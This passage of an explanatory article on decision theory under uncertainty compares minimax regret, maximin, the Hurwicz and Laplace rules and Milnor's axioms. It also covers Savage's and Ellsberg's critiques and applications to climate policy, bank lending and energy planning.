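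### Row adjunction

Minimax regret violates row adjunction, as it did when a new stock appeared in the investment example. A smaller table produces the same kind of switch:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without F | Largest regret with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 5 | −5 | – | 8 |

Minimax regret selects D when only D and E are available, but E when F is added. Option F has the largest regret of the three and affects the result only by raising the best payoff in state 1 from 2 to 5. According to Gustafsson, Binmore regards row adjunction as indispensable, and minimax regret violates that axiom. Binmore's proposal in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2015) uses the Hurwicz rule, which violates column linearity instead.

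Luce and Raiffa describe a case in which this kind of switch seems reasonable. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant turns down the steak for a safer dish, then learns that the kitchen also serves frog's legs. He doesn't want them, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that serves frog's legs is probably a good one and so less likely to ruin a steak. The example does not justify the switch under minimax regret in the table above, because there the appearance of F gives the chooser no such information about the states.

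Minimax regret also violates a milder version of the axiom, proposed by Chernoff. Under this version, when the chooser gets new options, an option rejected before must stay rejected, and an option selected before may drop out only if the chooser now selects some new option. Minimax regret fails because the selection moves from D to E rather than to the new option, F. In Maskin's statement of Chernoff's theorem, only the Laplace rule satisfies the milder condition together with symmetry, column linearity, convexity, admissibility and a weak form of domination. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz had already based his own characterization on Chernoff's axioms before Milnor's chapter appeared.

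A more promising defence of minimax regret denies that row adjunction matters. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, object that axiomatic theory values consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake, whereas they want to improve the choices people actually face. On this view, someone choosing only between D and E need not care what they would have done had F been available. But someone often decides which options to list, and an adviser who wanted E could get it by adding F, even though nobody would choose F.

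Dominitz and Manski propose other tests for rules. They consider a chooser who is unsure which states belong in the table and gives each one a degree of membership between 0 and 1. A good rule should respect dominance and ignore states of degree 0. Also, if it selects an option that is best in some state, it should still select that option when only that state's degree rises. When Dominitz and Manski multiply the payoffs in each state by its degree, minimax regret always passes all three tests, while maximin often fails. One reason is that every payoff in a state of degree 0 becomes 0, which may be the lowest number in a row, so maximin can choose on the basis of a state it should ignore. Minimax regret avoids this problem because the regrets in that state are also 0 and can never exceed those in other states. However, the third test still requires comparing an actual choice with a hypothetical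 one.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) accepts that minimax regret violates row adjunction. Its axioms concern only which options a chooser selects from each menu, rather than one ranking that holds across menus. They build on Stoye's axioms and add a form of the sure-thing principle, which says that a comparison of two plans should not depend on the cases in which the plans agree. Here the cases are the different data that the chooser may later observe. The paper proves that its axioms single out a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret. A chooser can therefore give up consistency between menus and still keep to a plan as the data come in.

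### Column linearity

Maximin selects (1, 1) over (0, 5). If both options' payoffs in state 1 rise by 5, the options become (6, 1) and (5, 5), and maximin selects the second. Yet the first option is still better by 1 in state 1, and the second by 4 in state 2.

A defender of maximin can answer that state 1 was the dangerous state before the bonus and no longer is. This answer would be stronger if the payoffs were amounts of money or grain. But they are utilities, which already reflect any extra value a bushel has in a bad year. Still, utilities are measured using lotteries with known chances, and those lotteries don't determine how to weigh a loss in one state against a gain in another when the chances are unknown. A chooser can therefore reject column linearity without contradicting how the payoffs were measured.

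Maximin also violates the coin-toss condition that Puppe and Schlag use in place of column linearity, which they find unintuitive. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the chooser gets to choose between (1, 1) and (0, 5) or instead receives 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. On average, (1, 1) becomes (5.5, 0.5) and (0, 5) becomes (5, 2.5), so maximin again switches to the second option. A supporter of maximin therefore has to reject both conditions.

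### Symmetry and ordering

Gustafsson argues that symmetry does not assume equal probabilities from the start. Someone who assigned probabilities to the two states would indeed rank (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally only if the states were equally likely. His reason is that maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also rank these options equally, and those rules do not in general treat states as equally probable.

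The symmetry axiom, however, has no effect between states that share no payoffs, such as the recession and the boom in Puppe and Schlag's example. The proof of the contradiction could not start with those states, because no two plans would correspond to (1, 0) and (0, 1). It would need states that share payoffs, such as two kinds of boom. One shared payoff is not enough for symmetry to have an effect. If the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in one state and 1 and 20 in the other, Puppe and Schlag's axioms allow a chooser to rank (0, 20) above or below (1, 1).

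The remaining axiom to consider giving up is ordering, which combines transitivity with completeness, the requirement that the chooser rank every pair of options. Jaffray and Cohen gave up the transitivity of ties. Giving up completeness also blocks the contradiction, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) may then be unranked instead of tied, which breaks the chain of ties behind the contradiction. Gustafsson's theorem fails for the same reason if symmetry requires only that neither of two options like these rank above the other.

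Gustafsson doubts that this is a rational way out. If two options differ only in that the payoffs in two states are swapped, and neither state is more probable, any advantage of one option has an exact counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason not to rank them equally. But his argument assumes that advantages in the two states have equal weight, and someone without probabilities could say they don't know whether they do.

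Such a chooser still has to pick something. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* describes choosing among undominated options as the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty. A ranking by dominance alone gives no help with this choice and doesn't even place (100, 0) above (0, 1).

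## Whether anyone is ever completely ignorant

Every way out of the contradiction discussed so far gives up an axiom but keeps Milnor's assumption of complete ignorance. Savage came to reject that assumption, arguing in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone with consistent preferences already acts on probabilities, whether or not they would put numbers to them.

### Probabilities from choices

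Savage preferred to infer how likely people think an event is from their choices, rather than ask them. He imagined a man about to open a brown egg and a white one, and offered him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If the man picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. Choices like this reveal probabilities only if they are consistent with each other, and Savage's axioms define that consistency.

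The first axiom is ordering, and the second comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman is considering buying a property whose value could depend on the next presidential election. If he would buy knowing that the Republican would win, and would also buy knowing that the Democrat would win, he should buy without knowing who will win. In a payoff table, this means that if two options have the same payoff in some state, the size of that payoff should not affect the choice between them. A chooser who prefers (5, 0, 2) to (1, 3, 2) must also prefer (5, 0, 9) to (1, 3, 9). Ellsberg notes in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that this corresponds closely to Milnor's column linearity.

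With five more axioms, Savage proved that the chooser must rank options by their average payoff under some set of probabilities. Such a chooser has no reason to accept symmetry and column duplication, the two of Milnor's axioms that express ignorance, so the contradiction does not arise.

However, the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to use, and someone with no evidence could satisfy the axioms with almost any. It also assumes that the chooser can rank every pair of options. Savage considered leaving some pairs unranked, to allow for indecision, but guessed that this would prove "a blind alley".

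By then he had also lost much of his faith in minimax regret. Suppose someone offers you an even-money bet of five dollars that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Your regret is 5 if you take the bet and lose, and also 5 if you decline and would have won. Minimax regret tells you to toss a fair coin, which cuts the largest regret to 2.5. Yet Savage expected his readers in 1954 to see a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment, and the rule makes no use of what they knew about cars.

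Savage still saw a use for the rule when its largest regret is small. Someone who follows it can then assure a critic that they will lose little by their choice whatever happens, which often isn't true of the critic's preferred option. He also admitted that many of his own probability judgments were vague. But he didn't think the rule could identify the best option, because it violates row adjunction. He compared someone using it to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there is goose, they will take duck instead of chicken. He called the rule at best a "rule of thumb", and in a 1971 preface he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

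### Partial ignorance

Most people who face a decision have some information but no definite probabilities. Luce and Raiffa called this partial ignorance, and pointed out that rules for complete ignorance leave out the vague information a chooser usually has about the true state.

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann had proposed a compromise in 1952. The chooser guesses the probabilities as well as possible and maximizes the average payoff under that guess, but considers only options whose worst payoff is no lower than a chosen floor. Hansson's traveller, for example, might guess that the chance of rain is one in ten, which makes leaving the umbrella behind better on average. With a floor of 10, the traveller can't choose that option, because it pays 0 in rain, but could draw lots with a two-thirds chance of taking the umbrella. This pays 10 on average in rain and 16 otherwise,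 or 15.4 overall, which is the best average that respects the floor. With a floor of 0 the traveller would leave the umbrella behind, and with a floor of 15 the traveller would take it, which is the maximin choice.

Ellsberg based his rule on Hodges and Lehmann's idea, and used an urn to show why such a rule might be needed. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

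Ellsberg found that people most often chose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the bets with known chances. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The choices also violate column linearity, since the second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize added to both bets in the yellow column.

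None of Milnor's four rules explains the answers either, because each rule ranks the two bets in a pair equally. The two bets have the same best payoff, worst payoff, largest regret and average over the three colours.

Ellsberg's rule gives each option the score

ρ × (average payoff under the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest average payoff under any reasonable probabilities),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the chooser's confidence in the best guess. For the urn, the best guess might be one third for each colour, while the chance of black could reasonably be anything from 0 to two thirds. If winning counts as 6 and losing as 0, the scores are:

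| Bet | Best-guess average | Lowest average | Score at ρ = 1/4 | Score at ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores reproduce the common answers, and the gaps shrink as confidence grows. At ρ = 1 the chooser maximizes the average payoff, as Savage recommends. At ρ = 0, if the chooser can't exclude any probabilities, the rule becomes maximin.

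A follower of Savage would object that this counts bad possibilities twice, since the best guess already gives them their proper weight. Ellsberg's imagined chooser replies that they know how little the guess is based on, and that when the stakes are high they also want to know how badly things could reasonably go. Ellsberg acknowledged that the rule has a drawback. It favours familiar courses of action over new ones, because the chances of success are usually less clear for something new.

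Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning about hypothetical bets rather than a controlled experiment. He was impressed that many people kept to their answers after thinking through how they conflicted with the axioms, and he reported that Savage was one of them. This doesn't show that they were right, and Ellsberg didn't claim that it did. He allowed that complete ignorance might be "rare or nonexistent", but thought that considerable ignorance surely was not.

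### The case for leaving probabilities out

According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz was interested in decisions for which the evidence is very sparse. Any particular probabilities would then go beyond the evidence. Even equal probabilities would, because they depend on how the possibilities are divided into states. That division makes no difference in Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem.

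Statistical problems can involve a more limited kind of ignorance. Suppose a health service must decide after a trial whether to adopt a new drug. If the true cure rate were 60 percent, a statistician could calculate the chance of every possible trial result, and so the average payoff of any plan for acting on the results. But the statistician may have no basis for saying how probable that cure rate is. Wald, as quoted in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), recommended his rule for cases in which such a probability "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

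Stoye (2011, *Theory and Decision*) gave axioms for such problems. Each state is a model, such as a particular cure rate, and each entry in the table is an average payoff calculated with that model's probabilities. The chooser has no probabilities for which model is true. Stoye derived maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret in this framework, and found that independence is the axiom that favours minimax regret over maximin. Independence requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when the chooser mixes both with a third option in the same proportion. It is close to the coin-toss condition that Puppe and Schlag used.

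The choice between maximin and minimax regret matters greatly when there are data. In an example of Savage's, one option loses 1 in both states, while another loses 10 in state 1 and gains 1 in state 2. Maximin selects the first. Suppose a free test identifies the true state 99 percent of the time, and the chooser could plan to take the second option only when the test indicates state 2. In state 1 this plan loses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 on average, slightly more than 1, so a chooser following maximin ignores the test. A chooser following minimax regret uses it, because the plan's largest regret is 0.09, while always taking the first option has a regret of 2 in state 2. Savage called maximin "utterly untenable for statistics" for this kind of reason.

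People who use minimax regret aren't always acting on hidden probabilities, though a Bayesian might suspect they are. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) constructs a choice from a short list of options in which no probabilities would lead to the minimax-regret option. The table that separated the four rules is nearly such a case. An even mixture of rows 1 and 3 does at least as well as row 4, so no probabilities make row 4 better than both.

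### Deep uncertainty

Planners call uncertainty deep when the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or its inputs. Climate policy is a standard example. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the most common response is to change the assumptions and check whether the conclusions still hold. This tests a recommendation but gives no rule for choosing when the conclusions change.

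Robust decision making scores each option across many possible futures instead of one. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied it to carbon emissions in five steps:

1. They combined five scenarios for population and the economy, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five of the damage from warming. This gave 100 model structures, which served as the states.
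2. For each structure they calculated the best path of emissions cuts, which gave 100 options. Where a structure had uncertain inputs with known probabilities, they averaged over them.
3. They scored every path in every structure, which filled a table with 10,000 entries.
4. They converted the scores to regrets and selected the path with the smallest maximum.
5. They looked for the assumptions behind the largest regrets.

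The selected path reaches zero emissions in 2050, mainly because emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. Among paths that missed the best total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the average regret was about four times as high for those that emitted too much. The largest regrets came from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path with the highest average welfare when all 100 structures have equal weight. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later. The choice of rule alone doesn't explain this gap, because the equal-weight path was not one of the 100 options. Among those options, the path with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. This path is the best one under the Laplace rule, because ranking options by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average payoff. The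 Laplace rule can therefore give either date, depending on which paths are available.

A study of bank lending compares the rules on a single set of options. Palaisti (2026), in *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity*, divided a lending budget among 16 industries, with at most 12.5 percent for each. The states were four climate scenarios from a network of central banks and financial supervisors, which doesn't assign them probabilities. With a payoff that counts both the compensation for credit risk and the expected losses, each rule selected a different portfolio:

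| Rule | Largest regret (hundredths of a percent of the amount lent) |
|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.9345 |
| Maximin | 0.4184 |
| Minimax regret | 0.2891 |

When Palaisti counted only the expected losses, the best portfolios differed in just one industry, which was entertainment and recreation in two scenarios and cars in the other two. Minimax regret split that industry's 12.5 percent share, with 8.87 percent for entertainment and 3.63 percent for cars. This reduced the largest regret to 0.0686, from 0.0967 under both other rules. The change is worth about $280,000 on $100 billion of lending, which Palaisti calls modest.

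Both studies use minimax regret, which violates row adjunction. The violation does less harm here because the options already include the best one for every state. Another emissions path that meets the same constraints can't beat the best existing path in any state, so adding it leaves the ranking of the old paths unchanged, as special row adjunction requires. But if a bank relaxed its 12.5 percent limit, new portfolios could beat the best old ones in some scenarios and change the ranking of the old ones.

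Some planners also give up column linearity. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026) measures regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost in each scenario. If one plan costs 12 and the best costs 10, the regret is 20 percent. If both plans then incur an unavoidable cost of 10, the regret falls to 10 percent, although the difference between them is still 2. The study also gives average regret a small weight, because minimizing only the largest regret leaves unnecessary costs in the other scenarios.

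The choice of rule doesn't always change the decision. Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, compared seven ways for Switzerland to use its wood waste, manure and other biomass, over 1,000 scenarios. Making fuels and chemicals had both the lowest average regret, 39 million francs a year, and the lowest maximum, 562 million. The runner-up does depend on the rule. Hydrogen had the second-lowest maximum, 593 million, but its average of 186 million was the highest of the five new strategies. The country's current use of biomass, mostly for heating, had a regret of at least 1,454 million francs in every scenario, while none of the five new strategies ever exceeded 816 million, so strong domination alone ranks all five above it.
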